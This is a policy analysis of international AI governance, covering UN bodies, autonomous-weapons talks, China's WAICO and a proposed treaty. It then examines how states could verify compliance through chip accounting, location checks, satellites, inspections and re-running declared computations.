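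In August 2025 the Assembly agreed, again without a vote, to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who serve as individuals, with no more than two from any country. It reviews the evidence on AI each year but may not prescribe policy. By the time the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the Trump administration had decided that the panel exceeded the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour.

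The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in 2027. It brings together governments, companies and researchers, but it cannot adopt rules, and its chairs issue only a summary. Governments came to it more interested in AI capacity than in safety. It could still make a later treaty easier to join, because poorer countries can use it to say what they would want in return for joining.

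Chatham House doubts that the UN can go much further, because the organisation cannot override its members' wishes on technology and consensus tends to produce a text weak enough for everyone to accept. A vote avoids that problem, but states that oppose the result can stay out. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

Bayer wants the European Union to take the lead in setting up her proposed treaty organisation. Companies, research institutes and civil society groups would take part alongside states, but governments would keep a veto over its basic ethical standards. The veto might reassure China and the United States enough to join, but it would also let either of them block important standards.

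### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. At the first, in The Hague, about 60 countries endorsed a "call to action", including the United States and China. About as many countries supported a more detailed text in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China declined.

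China declined to endorse the Seoul text, which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but two months later Xi affirmed that principle with Biden in Lima. In December 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a General Assembly resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, which also urged nuclear-armed states to keep such decisions under human control. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The comparisons are inexact, because the longer texts contained other things to object to and the American president had changed since Lima. Even so, China and the United States seem readier to make this promise to each other than to a large group of states without nuclear weapons.

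Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules before the review conference of November 2026, but not on whether the rules would be binding. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement.

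About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to the Greek news site InfoCom. The compromise gives the expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

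Some observers and former officers want states to prepare for negotiations outside the convention. Governments did this with landmines in October 1996, after consensus talks had produced only modest limits, and 122 countries signed a complete ban in December 1997. The ban greatly reduced the trade in mines and the number of people they killed, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided that they could not do without mines while Russia had them, and all five left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. A similar ban on autonomous weapons would put members that border Russia in the same position.

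### Clubs and China's organisation in Shanghai

The founders of a club can avoid these vetoes by choosing whom to invite. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of government institutes that test AI models. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. The institutes have run joint tests, which is more than most larger forums have done. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty open to countries outside Europe, but its members must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so few authoritarian governments are likely to join.

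Clubs founded on interests can admit a wider range of governments. The American-led "Pax Silica" aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals, and Chatham House describes it as a coalition of capabilities. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both closed autocracies, joined in January 2026. Pax Silica sets no limits on dangerous AI, though its members control much of what such limits would need to cover.

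China has its own AI club, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Brazil, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* also lists South Africa. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* notes that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed. India stayed out too, and The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) raises the concern that it will have less say over future rules.

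Eight more countries signed at the end of July, among them Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, and by November 38 had signed. China was the first to ratify. On 9 November its foreign ministry was still talking about preparations to get the organisation running, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Russian site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement took effect, but Russia's decree accepting it took effect that day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

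WAICO is unlikely to restrain anyone soon. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, explains that its agreement covers only civilian AI and lists four purposes. One is tackling AI risks, and the others concern developing AI for everyone, fair conditions for doing so and wider access. According to the Russian news agency Interfax, the organisation will also try to align technical standards and make systems work together. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026).

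If these offers lead WAICO's members to adopt Chinese technical standards, a safety requirement that China wrote into those standards would reach dozens of countries without a new treaty. But American companies would have reason to suspect that the standards favoured their Chinese competitors.

### Whether states divide by regime type

Liberal democracies and autocracies mostly do not take opposite sides in the recorded votes, which suggests that they don't want incompatible things from AI agreements.

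| UN vote | For | Against | Abstained | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2025 (committee stage) | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Nine states, including Russia and the United States |
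| Members of the scientific panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | Paraguay, United States |

In October 2026 a General Assembly committee again called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, with the support of 163 states. V-Dem counts 92 autocracies in the world, of which about five are territories without a UN seat. That leaves about 87 autocracies and at most 106 other members. Even if all the others had voted in favour, at least

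163 − 106 = 57

autocracies must have done so too. Supporting a resolution that binds nobody is cheap, so many of these governments might hesitate over a treaty. But they had no need to support it, and most of them could have abstained without attracting much notice.

Democracies have several times opposed AI proposals that autocracies accepted. The United States and Britain rejected the Paris statement that China and the United Arab Emirates signed. The United States and Paraguay opposed the scientific panel, while China and Russia supported it. At the 2026 review conference, the United States and Israel resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while Ukraine, which V-Dem counts as an electoral autocracy, backed or was willing to accept them, according to the Ukrainian site LB.ua.

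Some states that are not liberal democracies have also rejected texts that democracies supported. China declined to sign the ministers' statement at the Seoul AI summit and the text on military AI later that year, though most of the democracies present accepted both. Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States supported.

On autonomous weapons, a better predictor of a country's position is whether it expects to gain from the weapons an agreement would limit. The United States, Russia, Israel and India all have large arms industries and reasons to want such weapons. Ukraine's position is harder to explain this way, because it relies on drones more than almost any other country but also faces Russian drone attacks on its cities.

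In the United States, a change of president also mattered more than regime type. The country supported the autonomous-weapons resolutions of 2023 and 2024 under Biden and opposed the next one under Trump. WAICO's membership follows regime type more closely, since most of its signatories are autocracies. But two democracies, Brazil and South Africa, joined, and India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, did not.

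### States that stay outside

Countries that stay outside a strict agreement can weaken it without building anything dangerous themselves. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose draft treaty would halt work towards superintelligence, describes several ways this could happen. Members would have to pay to monitor non-members. A member could secretly move forbidden research to a country that nobody monitored. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful of researchers who emigrated might make a difference. Companies outside the agreement could spend less on safety and sell cheaper services, which would lead companies inside it to lobby their governments to leave.

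The cost of monitoring falls hardest on those who join first. Suppose that 60 countries have enough chips or expertise to need watching, that members share the cost of watching non-members equally, and that watching one country costs 1 unit a year. If *n* countries have joined, each pays

(60 − *n*) ÷ *n*.

Each member pays 29 units if there are two members, 5 if there are ten, and 1 if there are 30. A small country therefore does better to wait until others have joined, but if they all wait, the founders' share stays high. The MIRI team suggests that the United States and China should do most of the early monitoring, because they can afford it and already have large intelligence services. This seems right, though it would leave smaller members dependent on what two rivals chose to tell them.

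The team would also reward countries for joining by giving them access to members' computing clusters for approved work and by offering poorer states technical help. Countries that refused would lose access to advanced chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Members' citizens would be barred from helping with forbidden research anywhere in the world.

The MIRI team thinks that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies could control nearly all production of advanced chips, so it would not need every country to join. By the rough estimate quoted earlier, the two powers have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. The remaining 10% would become less useful as chips wore out. But better training methods would let people do more with each chip, and the team admits that this could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage.

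The paper's historical examples are less reassuring than it suggests. It cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as ways of dealing with countries that defy a global norm, but North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. A coalition that failed in the same way to prevent superintelligence, as the paper defines it, might not get a second chance if the paper is right about the danger.

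### Two powers first

Bargaining is easier between two governments, but there are other reasons to let the United States and China agree first. Smaller countries would have little reason to limit themselves while the leading developers remained unrestricted, and a agreement between the two powers would give other countries specific terms to accept, amend or reject. The MIRI team expects the two powers to bring in most countries that hold many advanced chips, since those countries depend heavily on at least one of them for trade and technology.

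The objection is that other governments would refuse rules they had no part in writing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes Guterres as saying of AI at WAICO's launch, "It cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies." China made a similar argument against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began as an American and Soviet draft, denouncing it as a way to preserve the two powers' nuclear monopoly. China and France did not join until 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three now have nuclear weapons.

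The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer suggests how founders can overcome such resistance. Twenty-four countries and the European Community initially signed it, and it restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help developing countries with the costs of complying, and every UN member eventually followed. The founders had to offer money as well as restrict trade. Their task was also easier than AI negotiators' would be, because chemical companies could make substitutes and no country thought the chemicals would decide the balance of power.

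The United States and China could leave others to settle parts of an AI agreement, such as how to share safe applications and who sits on the body that hears complaints. They could also begin with separate agreements on particular subjects. *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), which analyses 714 documents from the UN, the World Trade Organization, the OECD and NATO, recommends cooperation in specific areas over a comprehensive agreement on principles. Every country with a DNA supplier could join an agreement on DNA screening from the start. A limit on frontier training would need far fewer countries at first, chiefly those that have the largest data centres or make chips and chipmaking machines.

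Taiwan is the hardest of these to include, because it has no seat at the UN and Beijing regards it as part of China. A universal treaty negotiated at the UN would probably leave it out, but other arrangements have included it. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check its nuclear material under an agreement that also involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

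## Checking chips and data centres

States spend vast sums competing in arms and rarely agree to stop. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to the difficulty of inspection. They argue that fear of secret cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect. But inspectors looking for one weapon also see other things, such as how well a base is guarded. This transparency–security trade-off applies to data centres as well as missile bases.

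### When inspection is both good enough and safe enough

Let τ be the probability that monitoring catches a state that cheats. It has to be high enough to deter cheating, which sets a floor. But better monitoring usually reveals more, and at some point the inspecting government would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. That sets a ceiling. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

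τ(floor) ≤ τ(ceiling).

The floor depends on how fast and how useful cheating would be. If we ignore the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future payoffs, a state will not cheat as long as

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *G* is the advantage its weapon would bring, *k* is the programme's cost, and *S* is the benefit of the agreement, which a cheating state loses once the other side finds out. The part in square brackets is the chance that the other side finds out, either because the weapon works and becomes known or because monitors discover the programme first.

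In an example with invented values, *G* = 30, *k* = 1 and *S* = 10. If λ is 0.2, monitoring must catch at least 38% of cheating. If λ is 0.1, the programme is slower and gives monitors more chances, so 11% is enough. A state that can safely allow only inspections that catch up to 30% of cheating can therefore agree to limit the slower weapon but not the faster one.

If inspection revealed nothing except cheating, there would be no limit to how much of it a state could accept, and some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible. If a government's own spies and satellites can already detect cheating well enough, it needs no inspectors.

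Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections because the ships took years to build in yards that anyone could watch. They could not limit aircraft this way, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain resisted because they might also have discovered how far its military stocks had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard".

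In Iraq, the trade-off involved Saddam Hussein's personal safety. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the security organisation that had hidden his weapons programmes. That organisation also protected him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspectors, which Washington took as a sign that he was still hiding something. Coe and Vaynman think he would have accepted full inspections if they had been safe for him, and that these would have prevented the 2003 war. The second claim is doubtful, because many American officials wanted him removed whatever the inspectors found.

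The talks on intermediate-range missiles are more encouraging, because negotiators kept the limit and found a less revealing way to check it. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories either. Under the eventual treaty, the American inspectors posted at a Soviet missile plant had a sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

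*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that monitoring depends on how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is embedded in the civilian economy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places AI computing between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer or grow a pathogen. A large cluster of chips is easier to find because it takes up a lot of space and uses a lot of power. But the same cluster may serve shoppers, scientists and an intelligence agency. Inspectors could also learn which sites do secret work and how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power.

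The same inspection would probably harm China more than it would the United States. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for governments that control the press and conceal more of their affairs, because inspectors have more to discover.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency has run the best-developed inspection system for a technology with both peaceful and military uses. A state that accepts full nuclear safeguards tells the agency what nuclear material it has, where it is, and how each plant is laid out. The operator then keeps accounts, which work like those of a warehouse:

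missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.

Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and measure items, put seals on containers and use cameras to watch storage areas between visits.

Inspectors also need to know how much missing material matters. The IAEA's glossary of nuclear safeguards defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for waste. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. How soon inspectors must notice a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore visit stores of separated plutonium much more often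 than stores of fresh reactor fuel.

These figures are partly political. Moore (2025) notes in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which its member states might not want to pay for.

Until the 1990s the system concentrated on material that states had declared, so Iraq was able to work secretly on enrichment despite regular inspections. The world learned how far it had got only after the Gulf War. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, under which a state reports on more of its nuclear industry, including research and the manufacture of some equipment, and gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test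 the dust for traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, but the agency will conclude that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has accepted it.

### Where the comparison with chips holds

Like plutonium, advanced AI chips are expensive, hard to make and needed in quantity for the most dangerous work. But chips are easier to count, because they are separate items that can carry serial numbers. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg within the margin of error, which is ten times the amount nuclear inspectors treat as enough for a bomb.

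In other ways, chips are harder to check than uranium. Enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify, but a training run leaves no such trace. Low-enriched uranium needs further processing before it can be used in a bomb, whereas a chip that serves customers can be switched to training a forbidden model without being moved. Counting chips therefore sets only an upper limit on what a country could train. The number of chips needed to train a forbidden model also falls as training methods improve.

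The IAEA has also never fully inspected the countries that matter most for an AI agreement. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it applies nuclear safeguards in the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France only at selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. Those governments can also withdraw material from the system. An AI agreement would have to begin with countries like these, which nuclear safeguards largely exempt.

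The table sets out the main ways to find chips, with their state of development in early December 2026.

| Method | How far it has got | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared inventories | Companies keep records, but there is no international register | Chips that nobody declares |
| Tracking from the factory | Sales records and export licences | Smuggled chips and most Chinese-made ones |
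| Location checks | Working software, not yet compulsory | Chips without it, or with stolen keys |
| Satellite and power data | In use | Small or disguised sites |
| On-site inspection | Possible now, but no AI agreement provides for it | Undeclared sites |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Intelligence in use; no international scheme for whistleblowers | Small, loyal teams |

### From the factory to the data centre

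Under an agreement, each government would first declare its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors could then apply the nuclear accounting formula. If a data centre declared 50,000 chips in January, then received 8,000 and sent away 3,000, inspectors should find 55,000.

This would find chips missing from a declared stock, but not chips that were never declared. Counting chips as they leave the factory is the best way to catch those. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres because few companies can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the most advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

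But knowing who made a chip does not reveal who has it. CSIS also reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. In February 2026 Reuters reported that DeepSeek had trained a model on smuggled Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips. FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group, cites that report in support of compulsory tracking. These cases are evidence against relying on sales records. They are weaker evidence about how well chips could be counted under a treaty, because both governments would have promised to help.

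China's own production is a bigger gap. A chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese customer need not appear in any foreign record. It may also be less capable than an American one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) puts Nvidia's H200 ahead of Huawei's Ascend chips in software and in linking many chips together. An inventory would therefore have to convert each type of chip into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft treaty, and the two sides could dispute the conversion rates.

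Chinese chips could be counted using a method based on the missile treaty. Inspectors could stand at the gates of the few plants that make or package the chips and count what comes out, without seeing how anyone makes them. This would keep the manufacturing process secret but reveal the total. China might not want Washington to know how few good chips it can make, or how well American export controls are working. Britain had the same reason to keep inspectors away from its stocks in the 1930s. In return, China could ask for a count of American chips, which would be easier for Washington to grant because Nvidia already publishes its revenue.

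Both governments would also have to find the chips that companies had bought before the agreement, because even perfect monitoring of factories would not reveal chips already stored in a warehouse.

### Asking a chip where it is

A location check works by timing a message. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret digital key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so

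greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × (milliseconds for the round trip) ÷ 2.

If a chip's reply to a server takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 km of that server. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip had not gone to Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away. Slow networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer, so only a quick reply is good evidence of where a chip is. The method can show roughly which city a chip is in, but not which building.

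The main weakness of location checks is that smugglers could extract a chip's key and use it on a cheap computer in Singapore to respond for a chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart think location checks will probably need chips that are more tamper-resistant than today's. A chip cut off from the network would not respond at all, which should prompt an inspection, though an honest operator may have disconnected it for repairs.

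Software that verifies a chip's location already exists. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has built some, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory checks, says that prototypes work on Nvidia's H100 chips. The dispute is over using it on a large scale. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking duties in a proposed American law "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the law, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did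 not confirm Foster's account.

Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Under the version that a House committee approved in March, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's July 2025 text, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed alternatives to location checks, including periodic audits or certificates from American companies that kept control of the chips.

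Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced. A smuggler who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips to replace the missing ones. Rehman has no legal background, but the point is sound, and the IAEA uses random inspections at short notice for the same reason.

China has already objected to this kind of tracking. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reports that Beijing summoned Nvidia that summer over American tracking plans and other alleged risks in its H20 chips. The American law would also leave out chips that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. A treaty would need servers that both countries could inspect, a rule that covered both countries' chips, and limits on the data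 collected. Daley warns that a long series of harmless-looking reports, combined with data on electricity use and hiring, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

### Satellites and power lines

Satellites can photograph a large data centre during construction. The images show its cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substation, and infrared images can show waste heat. A government can also watch for new power lines and large orders of transformers. None of this needs the other side's permission, which is why national technical means, a state's own monitoring from outside, suited Cold War missile silos. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the 1972 arms agreement partly to better satellites, since a similar American proposal had failed in 1964.

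Unlike a missile silo, though, a data centre has many innocent uses, such as storing photographs or running a bank's systems. From above, a building full of AI chips can look much like one full of ordinary servers, although its cooling and power supply may reveal the difference. A government could also hide the chips underground or inside an existing factory. A large aluminium smelter uses hundreds of megawatts, so a data centre next door could share its power supply without attracting attention.

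Grid records would help to find an undeclared data centre, since its power use could show up as an unexplained load. But the state being checked may own the grid, and it could falsify the figures or generate power on site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The images are most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

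### Inspectors, spies and whistleblowers

On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count the chips, read their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They don't have to examine every one. Suppose that a site has declared 160,000 chips and someone has taken 320 of them, or 0.2%. If inspectors check *n* places at random, their chance of finding at least one gap is about

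1 − 0.998^*n*.

Checking 1,500 places gives a 95% chance. That is a few days' work for a small team.

Interpreting a gap is harder, because chips fail. If only 1% of them failed in a year, the site would replace 1,600, five times as many as the thief took. Operators would therefore have to keep broken chips until inspectors had seen them. Inspectors also need the right to visit sites that are not on the list, and this worries governments most. Neither China nor the United States would want the other's inspectors on a military base because someone had reported high electricity use there.

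Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect on both sides' behalf and report only whether each was complying. This avoids the trade-off if both sides trust the third party. But in the 1990s the CIA placed agents on some of the teams inspecting Iraq, and China would probably bring this up. Mixed teams, with equipment both sides had examined beforehand, would reduce the risk of spying but not eliminate it.

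The remaining source of evidence is the people who work on a secret project. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to detect cheating, and they think whistleblowing is among the easiest to begin because it needs no new technology. They are unsure how well any of these would work, since that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Much of Iraq's biological programme came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995 because of a family quarrel, and an agreement cannot rely on such luck.

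### How large a hidden cluster would have to be

The usefulness of these methods depends on how many chips a forbidden run needs. The number is

*N* = *C* ÷ (*F* × *u* × *t*),

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *F* is how many operations a chip can do in a second, *u* is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and *t* is the length of the run in seconds. Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as fast as an H100, and assume that it achieves 40% of this for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. It then completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need

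(5 × 10²⁶) ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 160,000 chips.

At 1.4 kW per chip, including its share of cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 225 MW, roughly the average consumption of 190,000 American homes.

| Training run (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Chips needed for a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 160,000 | 225 MW | 40,000 | 55 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW | 8,000 | 11 MW |
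| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 800 | 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 MW | 80 | 0.1 MW |

A cluster of 160,000 chips would be hard to hide because it would cost billions of dollars, involve thousands of people and need a power supply that foreign analysts could probably find. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a run of that size could be done with 320 chips. These would fit in about 40 servers and use no more electricity than a large supermarket, so satellites would not pick them out. The draft would still require them to be kept at a monitored site, since they are twenty times the number it allows elsewhere.

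Training is easier to hide if it is done more slowly, as the table shows, or spread across many sites. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers will increasingly be able to train one model across many sites. The 160,000 chips could be split among 32 buildings of 5,000 chips. Each building would draw 7 MW, less than many ordinary factories. The buildings would have to exchange a great deal of data, which slows training and gives intelligence agencies something else to look for, but satellites alone would probably miss them.

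Small errors in counting chips matter too, because an estimate good enough to enforce a high limit can be useless for a low one. As an invented example, suppose that China made a million AI chips a year, each half as fast as the chip in this calculation, and that foreign estimates were 10% too low. The 100,000 uncounted chips could complete a run of nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is more than 150 times MIRI's limit but below a limit of 5 × 10²⁶.

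A government observing from outside has a good chance of noticing a secret cluster large enough to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a few months. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the chances depend on how well the other side disguises the site and how long it is willing to wait. Below about 10²⁵ FLOP, outside observation is close to useless, and an agreement would need factory counts, location checks and inspectors with wide access. Outside observation can only partly verify even the highest limit. Satellites can reveal an undeclared data centre, but both countries already have large data centres for ordinary business, and satellites cannot show whether a declared one is training a forbidden model.

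The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice over nuclear tests in 1963. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the atmosphere but could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. They never agreed on a number, so the treaty they signed that summer left out underground tests, and both countries went on testing underground until the early 1990s.

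## Checking what the chips are used for and what the models can do

A government can know where its rival's chips are without knowing what they are used for. Inspectors could find out by reading the code and examining the models, but these are what the inspecting country would most like to steal. The host, the country whose data centre is being inspected, has to show, without handing over its models, that its chips do only permitted work.

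Baker and colleagues split the task into four claims that inspectors would have to check:

1. The host has described its declared work truthfully.
2. That work keeps to the rules.
3. The declared data centres do no other work.
4. There are no undeclared data centres.

A host that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch a false description of declared machines 95% of the time but a secret data centre only 30% of the time, the host will build the secret data centre. Good methods for checking declared machines are therefore worth little unless inspectors can also find most of the chips.

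### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of checks, so that one can fail without ruining the agreement.

| Layer | What it observes | What each side has to trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | The code, data and models that the chip runs | Inspectors trust the chip's designer and factory; the host trusts that the features leak nothing | Some chips have them, but a state could probably break them |
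| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Both trust a device that each has examined | Designs; the strongest version needs new hardware next to the chips |
| Physical sensors | Power use, heat and similar signs | Both trust the sensors and the machines that analyse the readings | Laboratory tests |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Inspectors trust that staff can speak safely; the host trusts them to report only violations | Could start soon |
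| Staff interviews | Contradictions and slips | Inspectors trust their own judgement of who is lying; the host trusts them to keep to agreed subjects | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepts pick up | The two rivals need not trust each other, but third countries have to take an agency's word | In use |

Inspectors would learn the most from security features inside the chip. With "secure boot", a chip starts only with approved software, and that software could make the chip sign a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model. "Confidential computing" lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. But American inspectors would have to trust chips made by Huawei, and Chinese inspectors would have to trust chips made by Nvidia. Such features also have a poor record. Baker and colleagues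 mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security chip with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem, because engineers can add them to existing chips and both countries can take samples apart first. But these devices only observe the chip from outside. Chips can use from under 1% to about 90% of their capacity for useful work, so a power reading alone does not show how much computing a chip has done. Scher and Thiergart favour putting a secure processor beside each AI chip to compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, though they expected most of the methods they reviewed to need years of research.

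The layers that rely on people work better because AI projects are large. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. A government would find it harder to silence such staff if inspectors regularly met them in private. These layers will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing.

### Re-running a random sample

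*How to Catch a GPU (2026)* compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only three include re-running the work that a host has declared. Re-running is worth following in detail because it tests the host's account directly. If the account is true, anyone who repeats the same computation should get the same result. The method has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The company records every job, including the model, the code, the input and the result. It keeps the record and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each entry, which reveals nothing but would expose any later change.
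2. **Choose.** Each side picks a secret random number and sends the other its fingerprint. They then reveal both numbers and combine them to select entries, so neither can steer the choice.
3. **Re-run.** The company hands over the selected entries to a small data centre that both sides trust, where inspectors check them against the fingerprints and repeat the jobs.
4. **Compare.** If the results differ, the company has to explain why.

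The trusted data centre is the hardest part to arrange. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting country supply and guard the computers, so that it can trust the test. The host would control the outer room, including every cable and everyone who leaves, and could shield it against radio signals. Ideally the only information to come out would be whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart call such a centre "a tall order", but they also rely on one.

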